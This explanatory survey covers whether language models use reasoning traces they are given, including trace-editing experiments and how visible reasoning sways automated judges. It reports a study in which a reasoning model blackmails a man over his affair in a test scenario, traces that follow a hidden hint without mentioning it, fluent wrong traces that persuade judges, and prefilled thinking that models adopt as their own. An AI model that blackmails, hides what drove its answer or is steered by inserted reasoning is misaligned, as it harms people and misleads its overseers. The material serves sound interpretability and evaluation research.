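# Whether language models use reasoning they are given, and how showing reasoning to automated judges changes evaluation

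## What supplied reasoning is, and how an automated judge works

Supplied reasoning is text in a language model's input that works towards an answer and that the model did not write there itself. People might, for instance, show a model a worked example before the real question, give it another model's solution, edit a copy of its own thinking and let it continue from there, or ask it to grade an answer with the working attached. An observer who sees only the output cannot easily tell whether it depends on the steps, on the last line alone, or on neither. When the model is the grader, the attached working can also change the grade while the answer stays the same, which is a practical problem for evaluation.

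### Tokens, traces and thinking blocks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token xₜ given all the tokens before it. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The formula doesn't distinguish who wrote a token, so tokens the model produced and tokens an experimenter typed enter the calculation in the same way, and both shift the probabilities of whatever follows.

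The clues a model gets about who wrote each part of its input are themselves tokens. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models on a format in which a whole conversation is a single sequence, with special markers for the start of each message and for its role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). The roles have an order of priority for conflicting instructions, so a sentence in the user's message may not have the same effect as the same sentence in the model's own earlier output. But whoever builds the sequence can put any text after the assistant's marker, whether or not the model wrote it.

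A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the written steps that a model produces before its answer. The steps usually help. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model on eight multiple-choice tasks and found higher accuracy with written steps on seven of them. The largest gain was on algebra word problems, from 28% to 43%. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which routinely write a trace in a marked part of their output, called the thinking block, before the visible answer. In an example from OpenAI, the question is "What is 2 + 2?", the trace ends "Simple arithmetic. Provide answer.", and the answer follows in a separate channel. When the model generates the answer, the trace is part of its context, just like the question.

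Prefilling means writing the start of a model's output for it. Anthropic's *Messages*, a reference page for developers using Claude, gives an example in which the user asks for the Greek name for the sun, with three lettered options, and the developer starts the reply with "The best answer is (". According to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, the model continues from where the supplied text stops. If an experimenter prefills the thinking block instead, the model continues reasoning that it did not start.

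### Where the reasoning can stand

A worked example is a reasoning trace from a different problem. Its final answer normally doesn't help with the current question, so only the method can be reused. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses a similar setup, in which a model condenses stored traces into cheat sheets of at most seven steps and leaves out the failed attempts.

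A trace in the user's message usually concerns the question the model must answer. *Trace as State* (2026) puts traces from a first pass at a task into the prompt, either before or after the task text, under a preamble with a description and a warning. It leaves out the separate visible answers from that pass, but a trace can still contain its own answer. Answer leakage is the point where the answer appears in the trace. From then on, a model that only copies from the trace would do as well as one that reads the steps.

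Developers can also place the trace in the system message, which normally holds standing instructions, or prefill it in the thinking block. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these placements in a small case study, using a line of reasoning for leaving Lincoln out of a list. When the reasoning was in the user's message, the models attributed the omission to the user's request. When it was in the system message, they referred to "the assistant's think section". They continued in the first person, with "I should avoid Lincoln", only when it was in the thinking block. This is thin evidence, but it explains why experimenters like to use the thinking block, where models treat inserted text as their own.

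Supplied reasoning need not be a full trace. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about text in images, prefilled an empty block, a trace with its quotations from the image removed, or a single name or number that was sometimes wrong. A single name or number contains no reasoning steps, so a model that adopts it can only be copying.

Outsiders have little chance to prefill the thinking of the leading commercial models. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the readable text in a Claude thinking block is a summary written by a different model, and that no setting returns the raw trace. If the interface returns a thinking block without its text, it ignores any text a user adds to that block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds that, for some models and accounts, the interface by default rejects a request if someone has altered the conversation before a thinking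 block. The company built this restriction to stop rivals from training their models on Claude's reasoning. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their study because the thinking tokens are not public. Experiments on prefilled thinking therefore rely heavily on open models.

In the remaining position, the trace is part of the work the model must grade, and the model is not asked to continue the reasoning.

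### Causal use and faithfulness

In an invented problem, a crate holds 12 rows of 15 apples, a grocer removes 30, and the question is how many are left. The correct working is 12 × 15 = 180 and 180 − 30 = 150.

A model makes causal use of a trace if its answer changes when the content of the reasoning changes and everything else stays fixed. An experimenter could change 180 to 170 in the trace, keep the question the same, and see whether the model now answers 140. Models choose tokens with some randomness, so a single try proves little. Hao and colleagues drew 100 outputs per question from each model under each condition.

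Faithfulness is a different property, the extent to which a trace states what actually produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues use an older definition, in which faithful reasoning "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

A trace can be causally used without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose the prompt contains a stray note, "answer key: 150", and the model works backwards from it, writing out the multiplication and the subtraction without mentioning the note. If the model then takes its final answer from the trace, editing the trace will change the answer, so the trace is causally used. But it is unfaithful, because it omits the note that influenced it. Now suppose there is no note, and the model has already multiplied and subtracted internally before it writes the first word. If it then writes down those same steps, the trace is faithful, but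 editing it doesn't change the answer.

Lanham and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning does not necessarily cause its answer just because the model produces the reasoning first. In early tests, they cut reasoning traces short or planted mistakes in them to try to find out whether the reasoning affected the answer.

Supplied reasoning changes the question of faithfulness. The provider, the model that wrote the trace, may have described its own process well or badly. The receiver, the model given the trace, did not write it, so the trace cannot start out as a report on how the receiver reached its answer. An experiment that only damages the trace and observes the receiver's answer measures causal use, meaning whether the trace affects that answer.

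### Four things a receiver may do

Suppose someone tampers with the apple trace in two places, so that it reads "12 × 15 = 170, then take away 30, so the answer is 160." The steps now lead to 140, the stated answer is 160, and the correct answer is still 150.

A receiver that follows the steps subtracts 30 from 170 and answers 140. One that copies the stated answer gives 160, and one that ignores the trace and solves the problem itself gives 150. The answer may also depend on the trace's style. For example, a receiver might accept the conclusion of an orderly, confident trace but redo the sum when the same numbers appear alongside "hmm" and "maybe".

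| What the receiver does | Correct trace | Tampered trace, confident wording | Tampered trace, hesitant wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the steps | 150 | 140 | 140 |
| Copies the stated answer | 150 | 160 | 160 |
| Reacts to the style | 150 | 160 | 150 |
| Ignores the trace and solves the problem | 150 | 150 | 150 |

After a correct trace, the output is 150 in every row, so an experimenter cannot tell from one correct output which of the four took place. Repeating the test over hundreds of problems helps only a little. If correct traces raise the receiver's accuracy, it was not always ignoring them, but copying could raise accuracy just as much as following the steps.

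Tampering separates the cases better, though not completely. A receiver that reads the steps carefully, detects that 12 × 15 is not 170 and corrects the error will also answer 150, exactly as a receiver that ignored the trace would. A real model may also follow the steps when the sum is hard for it and ignore them when the sum is easy.

### What a judge takes in and puts out

A judge is a language model that scores or accepts another system's output. Some judges give marks on a scale or pick the better of two answers. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) studies a simpler kind that either accepts an answer (1) or rejects it (0). In the paper's notation, answer-only judging is J(q, a), where q is the question and a is the answer. Reasoning-visible judging is J(q, a, r), where r is the reasoning trace behind the answer. The difference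 J(q, a, r) − J(q, a) is the effect of the trace on a single verdict. It is +1 if the trace turned a rejection into an acceptance, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if the verdict stayed the same.

What a verdict means depends on the judge's instructions. Tu and colleagues told their judges to reply with one word, "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The judges had no reference answer and could not write out their own reasoning. A judge that followed the instructions but lacked the knowledge to decide would reply "uncertain", which counts as a rejection.

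A judge's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Its recall is one minus the false rejection rate. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on correct outputs and its accuracy on wrong ones.

Say a judge gets ten answers, eight correct and two wrong. Without the traces, it accepts seven of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones:

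- The false rejection rate is 1/8, or 12.5%.
- The false acceptance rate is 1/2, or 50%.
- Balanced accuracy is (87.5% + 50%) / 2 = 68.75%.

When the same judge also sees the traces, it accepts all ten answers. False rejections fall to zero, false acceptances rise to 100%, and balanced accuracy drops to 50%, the same score as a judge that approves every answer without reading it. Plain accuracy is eight out of ten both times. When most answers in a set are correct, plain accuracy can stay high even when a judge has stopped catching errors.

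Readers also need to check what each paper divides by. Tu and colleagues report wrong answers accepted ("overconfidence") and correct answers rejected ("conservativeness") as shares of all answers. In one answer-only run, the small open model Qwen3-8B judged answers to factual questions, of which only 23.2% were correct. Its overconfidence was 38.2%, but 76.8% of the answers were wrong, so its false acceptance rate was about 50%. Its conservativeness was 3.6%, which gives a false rejection rate of about 16% when divided by the share of correct answers.

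### Evidence or persuasion

There are two opposed expectations about how a visible trace affects a judge, and one is that the trace serves as evidence. A judge that sees only the answer 160 has to solve the apple problem to check it, while a judge that also sees the tampered trace only has to detect that 12 × 15 is not 170. If checking is easier than solving, the trace should help most on problems that the judge could not have solved alone.

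The other expectation is that the trace persuades the judge even when the answer is wrong. Suppose the trace is based on a misreading of the problem and adds the 30 apples: 12 × 15 = 180, 180 + 30 = 210. The arithmetic is correct and the text reads smoothly. A judge may accept 210 if it checks the arithmetic but not the interpretation of the question, or if fluent writing influences it, even if it would have rejected 210 without the trace.

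Tu and colleagues suspected that both happen, depending on the judge. They compared weak judges to people with limited expertise, who can be persuaded by a fluent but wrong explanation, and strong judges to experts, who use the explanation to look for mistakes. They also questioned the evidence view, because checking a trace means verifying several steps and the links between them. A model that cannot tell whether an answer is right may be no better at telling whether the reasoning is right.

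Their experiments and others have since found that visible reasoning changes verdicts. Whether it improves them depends mainly on how the judge treats wrong answers. False rejections should fall whether the trace works as evidence or persuades, because a persuaded judge accepts more answers of every kind. False acceptances should fall if the trace works as evidence and rise if it persuades. A rise in false rejections would point instead to a judge that rejects correct answers because their reasoning is clumsy or contains a slip.

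## What happens when the reasoning text is damaged

Researchers have tested whether reasoning affects a model's answer by damaging the reasoning, first in worked examples and later in traces for the question the model had to answer.

### Worked examples with invalid steps

By 2022, researchers knew that a few worked examples in a prompt could greatly improve a model's answers to word problems, but they didn't know what the model took from the examples. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether the steps in the examples had to make sense for the examples to help. They rewrote every example by hand so that its steps no longer led to its answer.

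In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. They eat 35, and the question is how many remain. The valid reasoning is 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid reasoning starts with 42 − 32 = 10, the number of chocolates the sister has beyond Leah's, then adds 10 + 35 = 45 and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. This is nonsense, but it uses numbers from the question, stays on the subject of chocolates and ends with the right answer.

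The main test used text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, and 800 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model got 15.4% right after examples that gave only answers, 48.5% after examples with valid working and 39.5% after examples with invalid working. Wang and colleagues describe this as keeping over 80% of the performance, which is the ratio of the last two scores (39.5 / 48.5). Examples with invalid working kept 73% of the improvement over answer-only examples (39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4).

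The model did not imitate the bad steps in the examples, and when its final answer was right, its own reasoning was almost always valid. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had already learned this kind of reasoning in training, and that the examples mostly showed it what sort of text to write.

Other kinds of damage lowered accuracy more. Scrambling the order of the numbers and phrases in the examples lowered it to 23.1%. Swapping in different numbers and an unrelated story about the length of Patricia's hair lowered it to 11.0%, which is worse than giving no working at all. The model then often wrote about unrelated subjects, such as cats and dogs. That version of the example also ended with the wrong answer to Leah's question, so irrelevance may not explain the whole drop.

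### Whether strong models still use examples

Even in 2022, none of this damage had much effect on one model, Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on step-by-step solutions to similar tasks. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether newer models benefit from worked examples at all. They tested several families of open models on GSM8K and the harder MATH set, and told the models to reason step by step whether or not the prompt contained examples.

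The stronger models mostly did as well or better without examples. Some of the benefit others had measured from examples came from a scoring error. Common evaluation software took the last number in the output as the answer. Without examples, models tended to put their answer in a marked box, as instructed, and sometimes wrote more after it. With examples, they followed a format that the software scored correctly. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, the prompts without examples scored higher. Weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still improved with examples.

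Cheng and colleagues also replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", shuffled the words, or replaced every word. Accuracy hardly fell in most settings, which they took as a sign that strong models ignore examples. They may be right, but this test adds little evidence, because if intact examples don't raise accuracy, damaging them removes no benefit.

A model can copy from examples even when it gains nothing from them. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that took over steps, and even conclusions, from examples that looked like the question. In one case, the example and the question both involved the digits 1 to 8. The example split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model carried this over to the question, which was about divisibility by 22, and concluded that the digits in odd and even positions each add up to 18. The paper presents this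 as a harmful mistake, but the conclusion may well be true, so the case is better evidence of copying than of harm. If the number uses each digit once, the digits total 36, and the two sums must be equal for the number to be divisible by 11.

### Four edits to a model's own trace

Lanham and colleagues introduced the standard ways of damaging a trace for the question itself in 2023. They collected 100 traces per question from a model with 175 billion parameters and made four kinds of edit:

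- They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- They had another model rewrite one sentence with a mistake in it, and let the tested model continue the trace from there.
- They had a model that couldn't see the question paraphrase the beginning of the trace, and again let the tested model continue.
- They replaced the whole trace with a string of dots.

The paraphrased traces gave about the same accuracy as the originals, so the benefit did not depend on exact wording. The dots did not improve accuracy over having no trace, which counts against the idea that a trace helps only because extra tokens give the model more computation.

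The effects of cutting the trace short and adding mistakes varied widely by task. The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Two of those sets were at elementary or grade-school level, and the third was a harder selection of the same kind.

In one of the algebra questions, 30% of an invented population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of the whole population that owns at least four. The correct trace multiplies the two percentages and gets 7.2%. In the damaged trace, the 24% was changed to 20%. The model continued from the changed number to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, even though the question still contained the original 24%.

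A trace can also change many answers without improving them on average. On questions from a Chinese civil service logic exam, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but cutting or corrupting them changed more answers than on any other task except algebra. Comparing accuracy with and without a trace would have missed most of this influence.

Larger models relied on their traces less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, reasoning changed the answer less often when the problem was easier or the model was larger. Lanham and colleagues suggested that a model relies on the trace when it cannot answer confidently without it.

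### Bypass, correction and propagation

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested that suggestion on small open models. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In their worked example, the original step is "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The edited step says that she buys 7 and that the total is 12. The model can then do one of three things:

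- It bypasses the change and continues, "So she has 8 apples total."
- It corrects the change by pointing out that the problem says 3, not 7.
- It propagates the change and continues, "She now has 12 apples."

The table gives the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The last two columns give the propagation rates for Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model.

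| Questions | Gemma's accuracy before the edit | Bypass | Correct | Propagate | Llama: propagate | DeepSeek: propagate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more on harder questions, but the type of edit also differed between datasets. Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operators in GSM8K and inserted false claims, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer, in the other two sets. So they ran the missing combinations on Gemma. False claims in GSM8K traces propagated only 6.5% of the time. Changed numbers in BBH's multi-step arithmetic propagated 64.5% of the time, about 16 times the rate for changed numbers in GSM8K.

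Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of edit. But the type of edit did matter in multi-step arithmetic, where false claims propagated only 18.6% of the time, 46 points less than changed numbers in the same problems. In logic and counting tasks, changed numbers did no more damage than false claims. An error seems to spread most when the question is hard for the model and the edit changes the calculation that the answer depends on.

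The comparison within MMLU is more controlled because all the questions have the same format and received the same kinds of edit. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Errors near the beginning of a trace spread more often than those near the end (33.5% against 22.5%). The size of a numerical error hardly mattered, as adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as doubling it and adding 3.

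The split between bypassing and correcting is much less reliable than the propagation rate. A language model sorted the outputs, and when Jia and Mu gave it four different sets of instructions, the share of non-propagating outputs it labelled as bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled 500 outputs by hand agreed almost every time, and they labelled as bypasses many outputs that the model had called corrections.

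The human labels also lower the BBH figure, because the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample, the annotators found propagation in 24% of BBH outputs, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found it in 15% of MMLU outputs and in none for GSM8K, so the benchmarks stay in the same order, with a smaller gap between them.

The DeepSeek model propagated few errors, and its rates followed a different order, with the lowest on MMLU. Jia and Mu attribute this partly to its training in checking its own work and partly to how they selected its traces. None of the three models has more than 9 billion parameters so, given what Lanham and colleagues found about size, these rates are a poor guide to how often a leading model would follow a planted error.

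### Shuffling a trace without changing its words

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, scrambled the word order of each trace instead of making it wrong by changing a number. For each question, one model wrote a complete trace, then either the same model or a different one received the trace and had to give the final answer. They used eight such pairings of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models.

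Wang and Wei shuffled the trace at several strengths. The mildest shuffle kept sentences whole but put them in random order. A stronger one cut the trace into pieces of a few words and shuffled those, and the strongest put every word in a random place. The table shows one of the eight pairings on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on difficult mathematics problems with no answer options.

| What the receiver saw | MMLU-Pro | Hard mathematics |
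|---|---|---|
| No trace | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Three-word pieces in random order | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Five-word pieces in random order | 81.3% | 65.7% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Intact trace | 84.2% | 72.3% |

The order of the sentences made almost no difference. Unordered words kept 57% of the improvement from the intact trace on MMLU-Pro and 41% on the mathematics problems. Three-word pieces kept 83% on MMLU-Pro and 75% on the mathematics problems.

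Wang and Wei measure the effect of short-range order with a recovery score:

GR(n) = (accuracy with n-word pieces − accuracy with shuffled words) / (accuracy with shuffled sentences − accuracy with shuffled words)

A score of 0 means the pieces are no better than loose words, and 1 means they are as good as whole sentences. For three-word pieces on MMLU-Pro, the score in this pairing is (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6), or 0.63. Pieces of two or three words were enough to reach 0.5 in every pairing on MMLU-Pro. Some pairings needed five words on mathematics, probably because a piece has to be long enough to hold a calculation like "180 − 30 = 150".

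Wang and Wei tested whether the receiver just finds the sentence that gives the answer. When they deleted all such sentences, accuracy on three multiple-choice sets fell by at most half a percentage point. When they cut traces from the end, accuracy declined smoothly, with no sudden drop when the conclusion was removed. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the receiver chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no improvement, so general background wasn't responsible for the gains from the traces.

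These controls make simple copying an unlikely explanation for the multiple-choice results, but they are weaker evidence against copying in mathematics. Deleting "so the answer is 150" from the apple trace still leaves the equation 180 − 30 = 150, so a receiver could copy the last result without following the earlier steps.

### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also cut traces short, using newer reasoning models. They stopped each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded pᵢ, the probability the model gave to its preferred answer after sentence i, with p₀ for no trace. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. If the probability were 0.20 with no trace, then 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92 after the first three sentences, the boundary would be the second sentence.

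The rise was usually sudden. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. A Gemma 4 model often reached it after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. After that, the models often kept hedging and checking, but the answer they would have given if stopped stayed the same.

Scalena and colleagues then corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by adding or subtracting up to 5. When they corrupted 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers survived, compared with 95% when they corrupted the same share after it. At 50% corruption, the figures were 27% and 72%.

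They describe the text after the boundary as having little to no effect on the answer. That holds when the text is deleted, but less well when half of its numbers are wrong, which changed 28% of the answers. Text that repeats a settled answer is redundant while it agrees with the earlier steps, but it can still mislead the model when it contradicts them.

The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The receiver saw only the damaged opening when the damage came before the boundary, but could also use the intact opening when the damage came after it.

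Part of the pattern arises because Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace for a question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. On those questions, a model would be most likely to ignore its trace from the start. They also warn against treating the later text as useless, since it might help with follow-up questions or serve a purpose in training that a forced answer doesn't measure.

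### Causal bypass inside the model

All these tests change the text and observe the answer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, changed the model's internal values instead. They ran a model with and without a trace, then replaced the internal values at the trace's tokens with values from the run without it. If the correct answer stayed as probable as before, they called this causal bypass, meaning the answer did not depend on the trace.

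The method compares two drops in the log-probability of the answer. One, D, comes from replacing the values at the trace's tokens. The other, C, comes from replacing values at the same number of random tokens elsewhere in the prompt. The influence score is (D − C) / (D + C), or zero if C is larger than D.

The main results cover eight questions. Both factual questions scored 0, the three arithmetic questions scored between 0 and 0.125, and the three logic questions scored 0, 0.37 and 0.56. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that bypass is the dominant pattern.

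This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The main test used eight questions and a model with only half a billion parameters. The score can also be 0 when the trace affects the answer. For example, if replacing the trace lowers the answer's log-probability by 2 and replacing other tokens lowers it by 3, the score is 0. For at least two of the zeros, replacing other tokens caused a large drop. The answers were also extremely improbable to begin with. The most probable had a log-probability of about −12.3, which is roughly 5 in a million if the logarithm is natural. Factual questions depended least on the trace, as in Lanham and colleagues' study, but eight questions provide little confirmation of that pattern.

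### Whether the findings conflict

Wang and Wei found that the order of the steps hardly affects receivers, while Jia and Mu found that on hard questions receivers often follow a changed number to a wrong answer. Both can be true of the same receiver, because shuffling the steps removes the argument but keeps its results. In reverse order, the apple trace is "180 − 30 = 150. 12 × 15 = 180", which still contains every result, including the answer, 150. Changing a number leaves the argument in place but makes its results wrong. If the trace were "170 − 30 = 140. 12 × 15 = 170", a receiver that relied on it would answer 140 in either order.

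A receiver that behaved this way would be causally using the content of the trace, but it would not be checking that each step leads to the next. The order of the steps could matter more for a judge that has to decide whether a solution is valid.

Scrambled worked examples did a lot of damage in 2022, while scrambling the sentences in a finished trace did almost none in 2026. A likely reason is that a model uses worked examples as a pattern for its own writing, but only has to get an answer out of a finished trace. After examples with scrambled wording, text-davinci-002 produced scrambled reasoning in 14 of the 20 outputs that Wang and colleagues checked.

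Results from training also fit this explanation. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) trained models on 4,618 correct traces after deleting, inserting or shuffling steps. These changes lowered accuracy far more than errors within individual steps did, and models trained on the altered traces wrote incoherent reasoning.

The bypass rates also depend on how much the receiver can write before it answers. Gemma reached the right answer after nearly every edit to a GSM8K trace, but it could write out the rest of the solution and still had the original question in its context. Wang and Wei asked their receivers for the final answer straight after the trace. Without a trace, those receivers solved only 7–25% of the hard mathematics problems, so they depended heavily on whatever text they were given.

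The sudden commitment in Scalena and colleagues' traces can be consistent with the smooth decline that Wang and Wei saw when they cut traces from the end, because that decline is an average over many traces. If each trace has one decisive sentence, but its position varies from trace to trace, the average will still be smooth.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found gradual change within single traces, which averaging cannot explain. They gave a DeepSeek reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B, and picked traces that led to B without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt and supplied longer and longer openings of those traces. The share of B answers usually rose gradually with the length of the opening.

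The difference may arise because Scalena and colleagues forced an answer immediately after the cut, while Macar and colleagues let the model finish reasoning, 100 times from each point. An early sentence can make the rest of the reasoning more likely to lead to answer B long before the model would answer B if stopped. A forced answer therefore shows when the model has settled on an answer, but it can miss earlier text that influenced which answer it settled on.

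### What an edit cannot show

As with the tampered apple trace, an unchanged answer can come from a receiver that ignored the text or from one that repaired the error. Jia and Mu's categories separate these only when the model mentions the error. In one of their examples, the edited step gives not(True) as True, and the model then calculates correctly without comment. The human annotators called this a bypass, but the instructions for the original labels counted it as a correction. The output cannot show which description fits what happened inside the model.

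A changed answer can be ambiguous too. The model may have followed the false step, or the odd text may have disrupted its output. Checking whether the new answer is the one the edit implies, as 12 is in Jia and Mu's apple example, helps distinguish the two. They also found that words from the edit reappeared more often in outputs that propagated the error than in outputs that bypassed it, which supports the view that the models were using the false content.

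Deleting a step may not remove its idea, because the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues studied this in a scenario where a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. They removed a sentence, let the model continue, and repeated this until the idea no longer came back. All kinds of sentence seemed about equally important after a single removal, but once the ideas stopped coming back, sentences that laid out a plan were the most influential. Sentences about the model's own survival were easy to remove for good and had almost no effect on whether it blackmailed him.

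They also tested whether edits fail because they don't sound like the model. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. They wrote some by hand and took others from other models or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and picked ones with the intended meaning. The sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. The sentences the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail.

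In the blackmail scenario, however, 64.7% of the handwritten sentences shifted the plan in the text right after them, compared with 67.4% of the model's own sentences. The models apparently often returned to the original plan later, so an edit test that uses handwritten text can underestimate how much a model depends on its own reasoning.

Supplied reasoning is often text that the model receiving it would never have written. Jia and Mu point out that a model in use may get a wrong step from a search result, a tool, a hostile third party or another model's trace. Inserting a sentence the model would not have written is the right way to test whether such a step will change the answer. A small effect in that test is evidence that supplied steps have little influence, but it is poor evidence that the model ignores reasoning it wrote itself.

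## What happens when one model's reasoning is given to another

If a weak model can use a strong model's intact reasoning trace, a developer could run the expensive model once and reuse the trace with cheaper models. But again, a higher score alone would not show whether the weak model used the steps or copied the answer.

### Ten openings and two ways to answer

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired each of three stronger open models, as providers, with each of four weaker ones, as receivers, for twelve pairs in total. (This is a different team from the Cheng and colleagues who studied worked examples.) The study used three kinds of problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. ZebraLogic puzzles are about who lives in which house and owns what, and the answer is a grid in which every cell must be right.

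The table gives each model's accuracy when it reasons for itself.

| Model | Role | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Provider | 84.4% | 81.2% | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Provider | 76.7% | 83.2% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Provider | 70.0% | 75.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Receiver | 45.6% | 63.2% | 61.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Receiver | 40.0% | 63.4% | 10.2% |
| R1-Llama-8B | Receiver | 36.7% | 62.0% | 24.6% |
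| Qwen3-0.6B | Receiver | 15.6% | 40.7% | 8.1% |

Each provider generated one trace per problem. Cheng and colleagues split each trace into ten parts of similar length, then gave the receiver the first part, the first two parts, and so on up to the whole trace. At each length they tested two modes. In the forced mode, they closed the thinking block and asked for an immediate answer. In the free mode, they left it open so the receiver could reason further before answering. They ran each condition five times and took the most common answer.

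Suppose the apple trace stops after "12 × 15 = 180". A forced receiver has to subtract the 30 without writing anything down, while a free receiver can write out "180 − 30 = 150" and then answer.

Receivers given complete traces almost matched their providers. The average gap over all pairs and both modes was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, where part of the gap came from badly formatted answers. Scoring this close to the provider is a large improvement for a model like Qwen3-0.6B, but a receiver that copied every final answer, right or wrong, would get the same score as its provider.

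### Before and after the answer appears

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the receiver was copying the answer from a trace or using the reasoning. They found where each trace first revealed the answer and compared that point with the shortest opening part of the trace from which the receiver answered correctly. They counted only cases where the provider was right and the receiver became right when given an opening part of some length.

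| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced: first correct before the full answer appears | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| Free: first correct before the full answer appears | 88.1% | not reported | 77.1% |

On AIME, receivers forced to answer without reasoning further seem mostly to have copied the answer from the trace. In 94.5% of cases, they first became correct at or after the point where the trace gave the answer. Different receivers also had almost identical accuracy curves, although they differ greatly in what they can solve alone. When the same receivers could continue reasoning, they usually became correct before the answer appeared in the trace, so in those cases they can't have copied it.

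The method for finding leakage on AIME searched for the correct number anywhere in the trace. A number such as 60 can appear in a calculation long before it is the answer, which would put the leakage point too early. That error would inflate the 94.5% for forced answers and lower the 88.1% for free ones, so the 88.1% is the safer figure.

ZebraLogic needs a finer measure because a trace fills in the grid bit by bit. On average, the trace had already stated 82.8% of the cells when forced receivers first got the whole grid right, compared with 37.7% for receivers that could continue. A forced receiver can complete a nearly full grid by elimination, since the last house must have the last owner. Completing a grid from little more than a third of its cells takes real deduction or the ability to solve the puzzle without the trace.

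### What the receivers could have solved alone

A receiver that answers correctly before the trace leaks the answer can't have copied it, but it may have solved the problem without using the trace. This is a serious possibility on MMLU-Pro, where the receivers score between 41% and 63% with their own reasoning. Their forced scores already differed before they were given any of the trace, and their ranking changed little as the trace grew. Much of the 64.4% probably reflects what they could already answer without the trace.

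Unaided ability explains less on AIME. The four receivers average 34.5% alone, and the providers average 77.0%. Even if the providers also solved every problem the receivers solved, the receivers would solve only about 45% of the providers' correct cases without help. Unaided ability therefore leaves much of the 88.1% unexplained.

Cheng and colleagues also found 494 AIME cases where the receiver failed with no trace but succeeded when given an opening that did not contain the answer. That is almost half of the 1,080 combinations of twelve pairs and 90 problems from three years of AIME.

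Some of those successes must be luck, because a receiver gets a new chance at every length. A receiver that ignores the trace and solves a certain problem on 30% of its tries will get at least three out of five right only 16% of the time, but over ten independent rounds of five tries, it has an 83% chance of doing so at least once. However, Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose as the openings got longer, which this kind of luck would not cause.

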